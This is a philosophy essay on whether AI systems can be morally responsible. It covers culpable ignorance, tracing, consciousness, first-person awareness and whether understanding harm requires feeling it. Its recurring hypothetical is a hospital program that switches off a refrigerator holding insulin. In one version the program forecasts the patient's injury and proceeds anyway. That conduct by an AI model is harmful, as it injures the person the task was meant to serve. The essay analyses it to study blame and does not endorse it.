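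"Should have known" can also be explained by comparing the agent with others. In *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*, Timpe suggests, without defending the idea, that a person is culpably ignorant only if most people in relevantly similar circumstances would have known. To apply this to a program, we would have to decide which agents to compare it with. The hospital's program did worse than most human technicians would have done. But if it was never trained to check inventories, it did as well as any other program trained in the same way, and we would be faulting it for lacking an ability it was never given. Capacitarians themselves adjust their expectations to the agent's capacities. The comparison with human technicians may show that the hospital gave the job to the wrong agent, but that is a reason to criticise the hospital rather than the program.

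### Ignorance and indifference

Some people are ignorant because of faults that seem more blameworthy than a lapse of memory. FitzPatrick (2008), in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance*, discusses Mr. Potter, the ruthless businessman in the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, and supposes that Potter thinks his methods are permissible. Potter never knowingly neglected to examine his opinions. But he had the ability and every opportunity to examine them, and failed to because he was arrogant, lazy and dismissive of other people. FitzPatrick thinks this makes his ignorance culpable. Levy replies that Potter thinks he gives his critics all the attention they deserve. Since Potter doesn't see his vices as vices, Levy argues, he has no reason of his own to correct them, and we can't reasonably expect him to.

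Talbert agrees with Levy about what we can expect of Potter, but still blames Potter. In the film, Potter keeps $8,000 that George Bailey's uncle has mislaid, hoping to ruin Bailey's business and have him prosecuted. Potter deliberately injures Bailey for his own gain, and Talbert thinks this is enough to justify Bailey's resentment. Harman and Arpaly look for a lack of moral concern, so they can blame Potter too. Harman adds that moral ignorance can itself be blameworthy if it reveals such a lack. Talbert, Harman and Arpaly therefore reject step 1 of the regress argument when the ignorance is moral.

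But the ignorance in versions (a) and (b) is factual, and Talbert treats factual ignorance differently. Suppose plants suffer when we walk on them. Someone who had no idea of this would express no attitude towards their suffering by crossing a lawn. If she learned of it and carried on, her act would express the judgment that their suffering doesn't matter. Similarly, a technician who does not know about the insulin expresses no judgment about the man who needs it. On this view she will normally have an excuse in both versions, even though Talbert judges Potter so severely.

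Angela Smith is less forgiving, arguing that forgetting a friend's birthday can show that one doesn't care enough about the friend. A technician who never wonders what a hospital keeps in its refrigerators might likewise show that she doesn't care enough about patients. Talbert doubts that ordinary forgetfulness tells us much about what people value, and cites psychological research suggesting that we are too quick to see ill will behind an accident, especially when we have seen the damage. We should probably be at least as cautious with programs, since one that leaves a file unopened may be indifferent to patients or may have been given a badly worded instruction.

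Levy objects more generally that all these views confuse being bad with being blameworthy. Holly Smith's example of Clara illustrates the difference. Clara dislikes Bonnie but has always kept her cruel remarks to herself, partly to protect her own reputation. A teacher hypnotises her so that she stops caring about her reputation, and she insults Bonnie's appearance. The insults express a real wish to wound, but Smith thinks Clara is not to blame for them, because the hypnosis has disabled the other motives that normally restrain her. A program might be in a similar position if an operator had deleted its instruction to check inventories just before it started work.

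We may be able to tell more directly whether the program's ignorance matters by asking what it would have done if it had read the file. Timpe takes from Thomas Aquinas the idea that ignorance is no excuse if the agent would have acted the same way without it. In one example, a man who plans to murder his enemy goes out to practise archery, shoots at what he takes to be a deer, and kills the enemy, to his great satisfaction. Timpe thinks the man's ignorance does not excuse him, because he would have shot even if he had known.

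In version (b), this idea distinguishes a program that would have left the refrigerator running from one that would have switched it off regardless, which seems a morally relevant difference. But the idea seems too harsh in version (a), because it denies an excuse to an agent that had no way of finding out about the insulin if that agent would have ignored the information. The archer had at least formed a plan to kill, whereas the program in version (a) has only a disposition that played no part in what happened. We can distrust the program for that disposition without blaming it for the man's injury.

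### Foreseeing the results of one's own ignorance

A drunk driver may be too drunk to avoid a pedestrian, but we still blame him, because he chose to drink. Philosophers call basing blame on an earlier choice in this way "tracing." The regress argument uses a demanding form of tracing, but many philosophers require only that the agent could reasonably have foreseen the outcome at the earlier time, whether or not he did.

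Manuel Vargas argues that even this weaker requirement is often unmet when we blame people. In his example, Jeff is a middle manager who lays off long-serving employees in a rude and degrading way, without noticing that he is being rude. At fifteen he decided that girls liked jerks and set out to become one, and he succeeded completely. We are inclined to blame him for how he treats the employees, but no fifteen-year-old could have foreseen that the plan would lead to this. Vargas thinks we must give up either many such judgments or the requirement of foreseeability.

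Fischer and Tognazzini require foresight only of a general kind of harm. They reply that young Jeff could easily have foreseen that if he became a jerk, he would treat some people badly. He did not need to foresee that he would fire these people on this day in this manner. This is a good reply, but it needs a limit on how general the description of the harm may be.

Timpe offers some help with the related question of how likely an outcome must be before an agent has to take it into account. He imagines two equally skilled jugglers in a crowded station. Alvin juggles watches borrowed from passers-by, while Bertha juggles glass vials of mustard gas. They are equally likely to drop something, but Bertha has to give much more thought to the possibility. Likewise, the contents of a hospital refrigerator require more thought than those of one in an office kitchen. In version (b), anyone who considered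 the matter could have foreseen that skipping the inventory might lead to spoiled medicine, even without foreseeing this patient or this injury. In version (a), if there was no inventory to consult and nobody to ask, the agent's ignorance cannot be traced to such an omission.

Daniel Miller has found a problem for philosophers who, like Rosen, combine tracing of this kind with step 1 of the regress argument. A person might blamelessly fail to foresee something foreseeable. Step 1 implies that her ignorance excuses her, but the foreseeability view implies that she can be to blame for the result. Denying that anyone can blamelessly miss what she could reasonably have foreseen would remove the conflict, but "reasonably foreseeable" would then have to mean something close to "what she is to blame for not foreseeing," and it would no longer explain why she is to blame.

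### Training as the source of ignorance

Suppose that, instead of deciding to skip the file, the program in version (b) never considered opening it, because its training had not given it the habit of checking. The omission during the job was then also made in ignorance, and we have to go back to the training to trace it further.

In Rosen's notes from 1999, a man named Gus punches an old woman on the subway while on a drug that removes his self-control. If Gus is a novelist who took the drug to experience his dark side, he is to blame. If someone drugged him against his will, he may not be. Training an AI looks more like the second case. Developers choose the data and the goals, and training adjusts the program's parameters until its outputs meet those goals. No agent existed before training that could have agreed to it or refused.

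One might object that nobody chooses their upbringing either. Talbert makes this point about Potter, whose early choices presumably reflected early versions of the same vices. FitzPatrick answers that adults continue to reshape their characters through their choices. That answer does not apply to a program whose parameters stay fixed once training ends, whether or not it works for Potter.

Other programs might have a history of their own. If the hospital's program kept notes from one job to the next, and had deleted its copy of the inventory last month to free space, the deletion would be an ordinary benighting act. A program that could predict during training how its answers would change its later behaviour, and chose its answers with that in mind, would be more like Jeff at fifteen. Tracing therefore allows for culpable ignorance in an artificial system, but only if the system did something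 earlier, as an agent, that could count as the source of its ignorance.

Tracing connects an agent's ignorance to the agent's *own* earlier acts, so where the program has no such history, tracing does not shift the blame to its developers. If a colleague had covered the warning sign above John's button, the colleague might well be to blame for Mary's injury, but that would not make John's mistake culpable. Likewise, the program would have an excuse, and we would have to judge the developers separately, by what they knew or should have known. If none of them ever thought about refrigerators, and none knowingly skipped a test that would have exposed the problem, Zimmerman's regress argument implies that they have an excuse too. On a capacity view, they would be harder to excuse, because people who train a program to work in hospitals can and should think about what hospitals keep cold.

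## Which kind of consciousness awareness requires

A quick argument against blaming any machine goes like this. Nobody is to blame for a harm without some awareness of what she was doing. Being aware of something means being conscious of it. Machines aren't conscious, so no machine is ever to blame.

The argument uses "conscious" in two senses. Awareness may well mean access consciousness, which is having information available for use, while the claim that machines aren't conscious is plausible if it concerns phenomenal consciousness, which is having experiences. A machine without experiences might still have information it can use, so the conclusion doesn't follow unless someone shows that the awareness needed for blame must involve experience.

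Ordinary opinion can't fill this gap by itself. *Consciousness, free will, and moral responsibility* describes two ways a philosopher could respond to the fact that people connect consciousness with free will. She could look for arguments that support the connection, or she could argue against it and perhaps explain why people believe in it anyway. Both require more than reporting what people think.

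### Information that an agent can use

Neil Levy's book *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (2014) defends what he calls the consciousness thesis. *Précis of Neil Levy's Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (Caruso, 2015) summarizes the thesis as the claim that people are to blame for a bad act only if they are conscious of some of the facts that make it bad, or of what they take those facts to be. Levy offers this only as a necessary condition. He thinks luck prevents anyone from truly deserving blame, for reasons unrelated to consciousness.

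Levy's consciousness thesis requires that the information be "personally available," meaning that the agent can easily retrieve it for use in reasoning and that it is already guiding what she does. Retrieval is easy if many ordinary cues would bring the information to mind without a leading question. Levy thinks that personal availability in fact coincides with access consciousness. Despite its name, the thesis doesn't mention experience, and Levy says that zombies, though they feel nothing, "lack nothing in the way of awareness."

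A woman drives home while thinking about dinner. She keeps her distance from other cars and stops at red lights, though she may remember none of it later. Information about the traffic guides her driving, and she could report it if a passenger asked, so she can't excuse herself by saying she was unaware of driving. But if she hits a cyclist she never noticed, the information about the cyclist was not available to her, and we have to ask whether her ignorance was her own fault. Timmerman and Clancy (2015), in *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility, by Neil Levy*, mention this kind of negligence as one reason philosophers have come to doubt that blame requires consciousness.

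Both parts of Levy's condition matter in the refrigerator case. In version (b), the program could easily have retrieved the unread inventory, but the inventory didn't guide its actions. Version (c) covers two possibilities. The program might have weighed its forecast that the insulin would spoil and then gone ahead, or one component might have written the forecast to a log that the component choosing the next step never read. In the second case, the program recorded the harm but wasn't aware of it in Levy's sense.

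Levy bases the condition on global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s. On this theory, the mind consists of many specialised systems, and information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to a wide range of them at once. Levy says almost all neuroscientists working on the topic accept the theory, which seems overstated given how many rivals it has. He argues that broadcasting lets a person compare a fact with everything else she believes and values. Without broadcasting, the fact may still trigger a habit, but she can't consider whether it is a reason to stop.

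Levy thinks both leading approaches to responsibility need this kind of integration. Some philosophers hold people responsible for acts that express their values, and he argues that an act can't express a person's values if she had no chance to check it against them. Others hold people responsible for acts they control by being responsive to reasons, and a person can't respond reliably to a fact that reaches only one small part of her mind.

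This argument is about what information does, so if it is sound, it gives us no reason to require experience. But it requires more than storing data. Levy cares about broadcasting because it lets facts interact with the agent's own beliefs, commitments and goals. A program could send its forecast to every component and still have no concern for patients that the forecast could conflict with.

### Sleepwalking violence

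On 24 May 1987 Kenneth Parks got up from his couch, put on his shoes and jacket, and drove 23 kilometres to his parents-in-law's home. He choked his father-in-law unconscious and stabbed his mother-in-law to death. Parks had a history of sleepwalking, as did many of his relatives, and two sleep studies found abnormalities. The court acquitted him, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the acquittal.

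Levy uses "action scripts" to explain how a sleeping man could do something so complicated. A driver learning to change gear learns a series of movements, each of which triggers the next, and eventually she can perform them without paying attention. Levy also describes a woman who took a sleeping pill, got out of bed and sent three emails in six minutes inviting friends to dinner and drinks, and remembered nothing afterwards. Scripts like these respond to some features of the surroundings, which is how Parks could follow the road, but not to everything that would matter to the person if he were awake. Parks's mother-in-law begged him to stop, and Levy thinks her pleas never interacted with his beliefs and values.

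Sleep research makes it doubtful that Parks experienced nothing, and so doubtful that this is what excuses him. In *Shared EEG correlates between non-REM parasomnia experiences and dreams*, Cataldi, Stephan and colleagues (2024) recorded patients prone to sleepwalking and similar disorders, and questioned them immediately after 57 episodes. The patients described an experience after 56 per cent of the episodes, said they had experienced something but couldn't recall what after another 25 per cent, and reported no experience after 19 per cent. One patient described trying to save ladybirds from dying. These episodes were much milder than Parks's, lasting about half a minute on average, and nobody left the bed.

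Suppose Parks had dreamt he was fighting a burglar. He would have been having conscious experiences, but he still wouldn't have known that he was stabbing his mother-in-law, and it seems he would still have an excuse. Conscious experience is therefore not enough for the awareness that blame requires. We also can't assume that every sleepwalker lacks that awareness. Valomon, De Cuntis and colleagues (2026), in *High-density EEG signature of NREM sleep parasomnia episodes*, found that in 15 of the 36 episodes after which people reported an experience, they also said they had been aware of their own behaviour.

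The case is less informative about whether experience is necessary. Parks lacked the relevant information, so on Levy's view he has an excuse whether or not he felt anything. To test whether experience is necessary, we would need someone who had the information, could reason with it and acted on it, but felt nothing, and there is no uncontroversial human example. Semler also distinguishes what an agent needs to exercise moral agency on a particular occasion from what it needs to be a moral agent at all. Parks was a moral agent who failed to exercise his agency one night, so his case doesn't show whether a being that never had any experiences could be a moral agent.

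### Biased decisions

Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen (2005) asked people to compare a man and a woman for the job of police chief. One candidate was streetwise but had little formal education, and the other was well educated but not streetwise. Participants rated the man as better qualified whichever profile he had, and they treated his strength as the more important qualification.

Levy considers a participant who would have changed his mind if he had realised that his choice was sexist. The man was aware of a reason for his choice that was compatible with his values, but not of the preference that had led him to find that reason convincing. Levy concludes that he is not directly to blame for the sexism of the decision.

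Many people will feel that he is to blame. In a blog post, *Implicit attitudes and moral responsibility*, Levy answers that such feelings are unreliable because we tend to picture the man as having a genuine but hidden belief that women are inferior. Levy instead regards implicit attitudes as "patchy endorsements." In another post, *Implicit bias and moral responsibility*, he recommends working out a theory of responsibility and then applying it almost mechanically. This is reasonable advice, but it won't produce agreement. On Angela Smith's theory, even forgetfulness can show a lack of care, and she could apply that theory just as mechanically and blame the man.

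In *If Consciousness is Necessary for Moral Responsibility, then People are Less Responsible*, Caruso (2015) accepts what Levy says about sleepwalking and bias, but argues that Levy should excuse many more people. In one experiment, seminary students came across a man slumped in a doorway. Only 10 per cent of those in a hurry stopped to help, compared with 63 per cent of those who were not. Levy thinks the students who hurried past could still be to blame, since they knew what they were doing even if they didn't realise how much the hurry influenced them.

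Caruso replies with an experiment in which people unscrambled sentences and then had to interrupt a conversation to report that they had finished. Of those whose sentences contained words like "rude" and "obnoxious," 67 per cent interrupted, compared with 38 per cent of those given neutral words and 16 per cent of those given polite ones. Caruso suggests that those who interrupted were not conscious of being rude, only of some reason they had made up. This seems unconvincing, because they knew they were interrupting, which is what made the act rude, and were unaware only of what had caused them to do it.

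His example of Israeli parole judges is better. The judges granted about 65 per cent of requests at the start of a session and almost none at the end, and the rate recovered after a meal break. A judge who refuses parole because he is tired knows that he is refusing it, but he doesn't know the cause, which is what makes the refusal unfair. The same is true of the biased choice of police chief. Levy's account therefore seems to excuse people who don't notice an influence on them only when that influence is what makes the act wrong. This would excuse people in more cases than Levy admits, though in fewer than Caruso wants.

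Matt King and Peter Carruthers raise the more radical objection that we are never conscious of our beliefs, desires and other such attitudes. Levy replies in *A role for consciousness after all* that their evidence needn't worry philosophers. If King and Carruthers were right, it would be hard to hold a machine's lack of such awareness against it, since humans would lack it too.

### Companies and their members

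Corporations provide a more direct argument against the consciousness requirement. We blame companies as well as the people who work for them, and philosophers such as Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group can be a responsible agent in its own right. Few people think a company has experiences beyond those of its staff. If a company can still be a moral agent, then not every moral agent is phenomenally conscious.

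Companies are made up of conscious people, so defenders of the consciousness requirement can reply, as Semler notes, that consciousness is still necessary because it gives rise to the group's agency. She doesn't rely on the argument from groups in her own case against the requirement.

The reply replaces the claim that a moral agent must itself be conscious with the claim that it must be conscious or have conscious members. The new claim leaves unexplained how a group could have knowledge that none of its members experiences having. Suppose a pharmacist knows which refrigerator holds the insulin, and an engineer knows that the same refrigerator will lose power at midnight. Neither knows what the other knows, but the hospital's records contain both facts. If we say that the hospital knew the insulin was in danger, we attribute such knowledge to it.

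Even so, a critic can say that we blame the hospital because people in it understood why insulin matters and could have put the two facts together. The hospital's program has no such members, and the people who built it are not part of it in the way that the pharmacist is part of the hospital. The example of corporations may show that awareness can be spread across a group that feels nothing as a group, but it doesn't show that awareness can exist where nobody feels anything.

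Someone could also deny that groups are moral agents, and so reject them as examples of moral agents without experience. A company can be liable without deserving blame, and when we say we blame a company, we may really be blaming its managers.

### Knowing that the act is one's own

*First-person representations and responsible agency in AI* (2021) is about which conditions on responsibility an artificial system might be unable to meet. The journal *Synthese* first published it under the names of Miguel Ángel Sebastián and Fernando Rudy-Hiller but corrected the author list the following month, and Sebastián is now the only listed author.

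Like Levy, Sebastián thinks the relevant kind of consciousness concerns the availability of information. He understands a belief by what it does. Someone who believes a refrigerator is full will draw conclusions from this, report it sincerely and act on it. John Searle objects that a machine's states represent things only in a borrowed sense, because genuine representation depends on consciousness. Sebastián replies with Nicholas Shea's theory that, roughly, an internal state represents something if the system uses the state's relation to the world to succeed at a task, and if evolution, learning from feedback or a similar process has stabilised that success. Machines that learn from feedback can meet these conditions.

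Sebastián then turns to what the agent must be aware of. He sees no difficulty with consequences and alternatives, since programs already predict the results of buying or selling a share. He thinks moral significance is no harder, because a program only needs a function that takes an act and its circumstances and returns a verdict such as "wrong" or "permissible." But returning such a verdict need not amount to having a moral belief. Sebastián considers the objection that machines don't understand what makes wrong acts wrong, and replies that the language model GPT-3 could already hold an intelligible conversation, so similar systems might hold a moral one. But a system might be able to talk about wrongness without understanding it, and some philosophers think that understanding harm requires having felt pain.

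Sebastián sees the serious difficulty as awareness of the act as one's own. If someone asks why you are ringing a bell and you answer that you didn't know you were ringing it, you weren't ringing it intentionally. Philosophers call awareness of oneself as oneself *de se* awareness, and Sebastián illustrates it with a story about a woman called Marta.

Marta believes that people with COVID-19 should stay at home. She takes a new test that changes the colour of an infected person's nose. Her nose changes colour, but she doesn't see it because of a sudden change in the light, and she sets off for the cinema. On her way out, a neighbour shouts that Marta is going to the cinema with COVID-19. Marta believes this, but assumes that the neighbour means another Marta. She now knows that Marta is going to the cinema with COVID-19 and that this is wrong. She also knows that she herself is going to the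 cinema, but she doesn't know that *she* is going there with COVID-19. Sebastián thinks that she is not responsible until she knows this.

Marta could clear up the mistake by learning another fact, for instance that nobody else in the building is called Marta. Sebastián's other example is meant to show that some ignorance of this kind would remain however many such facts one learned. It adapts a thought experiment by David Lewis about two gods. The robots C-3PO and R2-D2 know every impersonal fact about their surroundings, meaning every fact one could write down without words like "I" and "here." They both know that R2-D2 is beeping and that C-3PO is naming events out loud. But C-3PO can't work out from these facts that it is C-3PO, or that it is the one naming events.

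It would not help C-3PO to check whether the voice is coming from its own loudspeaker. The impersonal facts include only that the voice is coming from C-3PO's loudspeaker. To know that this loudspeaker is its own, the robot would already need the kind of knowledge that the list leaves out.

### Whether first-person awareness needs experience

If we knew what the two robots know, we would have no trouble telling which of them we were. Sebastián points out that we have conscious experience as well as knowledge of the impersonal facts, and philosophers such as Manuel García-Carpintero, Christopher Peacocke and François Recanati have used experience to explain first-person thought. If they are right, a machine that feels nothing can't be aware of an act as its own, and the consciousness requirement follows after all. Sebastián doesn't think the example proves this, because it shows only that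 impersonal knowledge is not enough, and the missing element might be something other than experience.

He also objects that using experience to explain first-person thought explains one mystery with a greater one. He proposes instead that basic first-person representation comes from the role some states play in keeping a system going, as living things maintain themselves. He sees no reason in principle why a machine could not do the same. Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and Ofra Magidor deny that first-person representation is a special kind of representation at all, and Sebastián accepts that if they are right, our reluctance to treat machines as moral agents loses its justification.

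Suppose that the hospital runs several copies of its program, and that all of them receive the message "Agent 7 has switched off the insulin refrigerator." Agent 7 doesn't know that it is agent 7, so it reports the matter as another copy's mistake. If it then connects the message with the switch under its own control, it can turn the refrigerator back on. The program now uses the information differently, and we can describe this change without mentioning experience. A defender of the experience view can answer that we have only described a link between a name and some controls, and that a thermostat is linked to its heater without being aware of anything as its own. This objection has some force, although a thermostat has none of the agent's other capacities. But the defender still has to explain why adding experience would turn such a link into awareness of oneself. Tests of self-knowledge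 in language models may show whether a system has such links, but they can't settle whether the links are enough for that awareness.

Farina (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Systems, Responsibility and Agential Self-Awareness*, builds on Sebastián's paper and comes closer to the experience view. In her example, Eva throws a cricket ball through a shop window without being aware that she is the one throwing it. If we ask Eva why she did it, she will say that she didn't. Farina argues that awareness of oneself as an agent depends on having a "minimal self," which she understands, following the phenomenological tradition, as a sense that one's experiences are one's own. A minimal self doesn't require reflecting on oneself, but it does require being able to sense something, so she thinks that whether machines can be responsible depends on whether they can be phenomenally conscious. She also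 suggests that a sense of ownership might require something like a living body, and discusses an artificial stingray that Harvard scientists made from living tissue in 2016, which could swim towards a light.

Eva's case supports Sebastián's requirement, but not the further claim that experience is required. Eva lacks the information that she is throwing the ball, which is enough to explain why we hesitate to blame her. Farina derives the need for experience from her account of the self, but a philosopher who explains the self by self-maintenance, as Sebastián does, can accept everything she says about Eva. Farina herself concludes only that a sense of ownership *may* be necessary for responsibility.

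More recently, Perconti (2026) suggests that self-consciousness is a kind of social technology. In his view, it makes our practice of attributing mental states to one another durable, as writing does for memory. It gives people a lasting first-person position from which they can monitor their states, connect episodes into a history and remain answerable for their commitments. With AI, he says, memory, agency and responsibility are distributed across models, users, interfaces and institutions. If the hospital replaced the model behind its program overnight but kept the old notes, it would be unclear who could answer the next day for what "I" did to the refrigerator.

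Sebastián would treat that as a separate problem. He says that whether a later person is the same as an earlier one matters for punishing her, but that someone can be blameworthy for an act even if she stops existing immediately afterwards. On his view, whether the program in version (c) was to blame would depend on whether it was aware, as it cut the power, that it was the one spoiling the insulin, so replacing the model would not settle the question.

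## Whether understanding harm requires being able to feel it

Suppose the hospital's program meets all the requirements discussed so far. It has forecast that the man with diabetes will become seriously ill, it can use the forecast in choosing its next step, and it registers that it is the one cutting the power. It therefore has access consciousness of the harm. A critic may still say that the program doesn't understand what it is doing, because it has never been ill or in pain, and "seriously ill" is just a phrase it handles correctly. Véliz defends a view like this, and Semler replies to her and to several philosophers who argue similarly.

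### Moral zombies

Véliz asks whether a philosophical zombie could be a moral agent. It could donate to charity or betray a friend, and it would say the right things about guilt, but it would never feel guilty. She grants that we can imagine these creatures and that they could do a lot of harm, as hurricanes can. But she thinks it is incoherent to suppose that they could be responsible for the harm. Her main argument is roughly this:

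1. A being is morally responsible for inflicting pain only if it understands what inflicting pain means.
2. Only a being that has felt pain can understand this.
3. Zombies have never felt pain, and neither have algorithms.
4. So neither zombies nor algorithms are morally responsible for inflicting pain.

Véliz concludes more broadly that they are not moral agents at all. But much wrongdoing causes no pain. A thief may take money from an old man who never misses it, and someone may break a promise to a friend who has since died. Véliz also says an agent needs a sense of what it feels like to be harmed, but being wronged in these ways doesn't feel like anything. So even if all three premises are true, a being that feels nothing might still understand some wrongs and be to blame for them.

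Premise 2 also requires more than phenomenal consciousness. The philosophical Vulcan is conscious, but its experiences never feel good or bad, so it would fail the test along with the zombie. Someone can therefore think that moral agents must be conscious without accepting Véliz's argument.

Véliz also makes a more practical argument. James Moor distinguished machines that can identify and solve ethical problems from "full ethical agents," which also have consciousness, intentionality and free will. Véliz rejects the distinction because she thinks nothing could identify and solve ethical problems without sentience. Morality, in her view, is not a set of rules that anyone could apply regardless of their moral competence. An engineer might tell a program never to make people cry, as a stand-in for not making them suffer, but vaccinating a child makes the child cry. The engineer can add an exception,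 but the program will eventually meet a case that nobody anticipated.

Semler considers a similar argument by Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and B. J. Strawser. She says that if the difficulty is that nobody can write morality down as rules, it concerns how we program machines and not consciousness, since a machine without feelings need not follow a rulebook. Using this argument against moral zombies raises a further problem, because a zombie by definition handles new cases exactly as well as a human being does. If a zombie is not a moral agent, the reason can't be that it makes mistakes about vaccinations, so Véliz has to rely on premise 2.

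### The concept of pain

One could defend premise 2 by arguing that someone who has never felt pain lacks the concept of pain, or at least the concept that matters to morality. Semler replies that we have two ways of thinking about pain. I can think of pain as what I feel when I burn my hand, but when I think about your burnt hand, I use a third-person concept of pain, which I could apply to you without feeling anything.

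Semler then imagines an agent that has every part of the concept of pain except the first-person part. It knows that people in pain want the pain to stop, that pain affects how they act, and that causing it is bad. She thinks this is enough for the agent to know its obligations. It doesn't have the whole concept, but nobody has the whole of any concept. People who have never touched sandpaper can still have the concept of it and know that it is rough.

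She doesn't think using the word "pain" correctly in a few sentences is enough. Someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. Similarly, having moral concepts plausibly involves being able to distinguish moral rules from mere conventions. These conditions are demanding, but they concern what an agent can do with a concept.

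Raffaele Rodogno argues that at least one moral concept, *morally wrong*, depends on feeling. As Semler explains his view, we can use this concept correctly only if we have mastered when certain emotions are appropriate. He compares it to the concept *red*. A blind woman with a device that reports the frequency of light could make most of the inferences about colour that sighted people make. But she couldn't grasp why some colours are calming and others are not, because that depends on how the colours look. Rodogno thinks someone without moral emotions would likewise miss something about wrongness.

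Semler answers that it would be too strict to deny that the blind woman has a concept of red just because she can't make a few of the inferences. Semler also doubts that the woman is unable to make them. The woman could learn that blue calms people, study how it affects their brains, and even guess that red suggests anger because people associate it with fire and blood. Rodogno also says that children need emotions to learn what wrongness is. Semler accepts that people learn partly in this way, but thinks an agent might learn the concept from examples or definitions instead.

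I think these replies are mostly successful. An unfeeling agent may even be able to meet Rodogno's condition, since knowing when anger is appropriate is different from being angry. A judge, for example, can decide that a victim's resentment is justified without sharing it. But the critic can accept all this and still say that the agent has the concept of wrongness without really understanding why anything is wrong.

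### What understanding consists of

Semler's paper shares its title and main thesis with a chapter of her Oxford thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), which Véliz supervised together with Alison Hills. Semler takes her account of understanding from Hills, who described in 2009 what someone must be able to do in order to understand why something is the case. Suppose that switching off the refrigerator was wrong because a man needed the insulin inside it. Someone who understands why it was wrong can do six things:

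1. Follow the explanation when another person gives it.
2. Give the explanation in her own words.
3. Conclude that the act was wrong, or probably wrong, from the information that the man needed the insulin.
4. Draw the corresponding conclusion in a similar case, such as one in which the refrigerator holds donated blood.
5. Give the right explanation when told only that the act was wrong.
6. Give the right explanation in the similar case when told only that *that* act was wrong.

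Semler says that none of these abilities requires consciousness, because they all consist in reasoning and applying concepts to new situations. But they require more than following rules. She mentions a man who follows a moral rulebook and gives each reason the weight the book assigns, but understands nothing. He might learn from the rulebook what to do about insulin, but abilities 4 and 6 would require him to see what insulin and donated blood have in common. Semler's claim is about what an artificial system could do, but in her thesis she argues that existing AI systems lack moral understanding and even mental states.

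Kenneth Einar Himma lists similar abilities but draws the opposite conclusion. In *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, he says that a moral agent must be able to choose its acts freely and must know right from wrong. To know right from wrong, it must have moral concepts, grasp basic principles, identify the facts that make a principle relevant, and apply the principle correctly in clear cases. For example, it must see that rules against harming people apply to pointing a loaded gun at someone's head and pulling the trigger. Himma admits that none of these conditions refers to consciousness, but he thinks it is reasonable to suppose that all of them, including the capacities for deliberation and understanding, presuppose it. The gun example gives little support to this, because we can describe what the agent must recognise and how it must reason without saying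 anything about how it feels. Himma's better argument is about praise and punishment.

More recently, *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) takes a position between these two. It counts forming rules, checking them for consistency and generalising from them as genuine moral reasoning, even if the reasoner has no experiences. But it leaves open whether full moral agency and moral responsibility require consciousness.

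Some philosophers think moral understanding includes more than the abilities Hills describes. Wendell Wallach and Shannon Vallor say that moral agents understand moral life in a "holistic, integrated, and richly embodied sense." Semler replies that most people would fail this test, since even philosophers find it hard to make their moral views coherent. Sliwa objects that Hills's approach confuses having moral understanding with being able to put it into words, and thinks that our feelings give us a fuller conception of what makes an act wrong. But on Sliwa's account, feelings are only one way to get moral understanding, so an agent might get it in some other way.

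A harder problem for Semler appears if we keep asking the program for explanations. The program might say that switching off the refrigerator was wrong because the man needed the insulin, and that this mattered because he would become seriously ill without it. If we then ask what is bad about being ill, it might answer that it feels awful. This is a good answer, and the program could give it in its own words, but it refers to something the program has never experienced. A critic could say that the program has passed Hills's test by repeating an explanation whose last step it doesn't understand.

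Whether this is a serious problem depends on what makes pain bad. A colour-blind driver who knows that the top light means stop can't use his colour-blindness as an excuse for driving through a red light, because he knows everything about the light that matters. If pain is bad because people want it to stop, the program may be like this driver, since it can know what people want without feeling what they feel. But if pain is bad because of what it is like, the program seems to be missing what makes causing it wrong. Semler needs to say more about how her agent could know why pain is bad, and not only that it is.

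Even then, blame may not require this last piece of understanding. The program would know that it was causing something terrible, that the man would do almost anything to avoid it, and that it could easily have left the refrigerator running. We probably wouldn't excuse a human technician who knew all this but had never thought about why pain is bad.

### Extrapolating from one's own experience

Véliz thinks it is enough for an agent to have some sense of what pleasure and pain are like. She doesn't require it to have experienced the exact harm it causes, which would be unreasonable because nobody has felt every kind of pain. A person who has never given birth can still sympathise with a woman in labour. In a footnote to her published paper, Véliz describes someone who is persuaded by a philosophical argument to give money to relieve poverty. He has never been extremely poor, but he can imagine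 what it must be like by extrapolating from his own suffering. Véliz says that any human being knows enough about suffering to dread extreme poverty in a way that a being without sentience does not.

Semler points out that a man can understand that how women are treated at work matters morally without knowing what it is like to be a woman at work, and that people who have never been refugees can understand why it matters that someone is a refugee. If we denied this, we would excuse people too easily for failing to understand. Véliz's best reply is that these people have all suffered in some way and can extrapolate from that, so she can accept Semler's examples without giving up her view.

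Semler therefore questions whether extrapolation is what gives us understanding. Mel has been sad, but knowing what her own sadness was like doesn't mean she understands depression, and a depressed friend could reasonably object if she claimed to. Semler also borrows L. Dror's point that someone who isn't oppressed may not know exactly what an oppressed person's pain feels like, but what matters is that it hurts, and perhaps how much. In Semler's last example, we can't imagine what it is like for an octopus to suffer, but we understand why it is wrong to make one suffer.

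I think the octopus example supports Véliz. We can't imagine most of an octopus's experience, but when we say that it suffers, we suppose that its experience is like ours in one respect: it is bad to undergo. We may have the idea of a bad experience only because some of our own have been bad. Similarly, Mel's sadness is a poor guide to depression, but she might still learn from it that depression is a state one would want to escape.

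Semler concedes that her examples all involve conscious people. No existing entity has moral understanding without consciousness, so she calls her claim that such an entity is possible "to some extent, speculative" and describes this as a limitation of her argument. She claims only to have shifted the burden of proof to those who think understanding requires experience. They must explain why knowing that pain is bad, without having felt it, is not enough to understand wrongness. They must also explain how some acquaintance with a bad experience helps an agent understand morality in general, including wrongs that are nothing like that experience.

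Véliz's footnote on poverty partly meets the second demand. The dread of poverty connects one's own suffering with a harm one has never experienced. But this is a dread of becoming poor oneself. A selfish man might feel it as much as anyone and give nothing to the poor, so understanding why other people's poverty matters must involve more than dread. Véliz might reply that the selfish man at least has the feelings that such an understanding draws on, whereas a zombie doesn't.

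Semler challenges this answer by imagining a zombie that has harmed someone. The zombie knows that what it did was wrong, can explain why, and offers to compensate the victim, but it doesn't know what it is like to be harmed. Semler can't see why that alone should stop us from holding it responsible. The example does make the zombie seem responsible, but it doesn't show that Véliz is wrong, because she denies that the zombie knows what Semler says it knows. We can agree on everything the zombie says and does and still disagree about whether it understands.

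### Being moved by a reason

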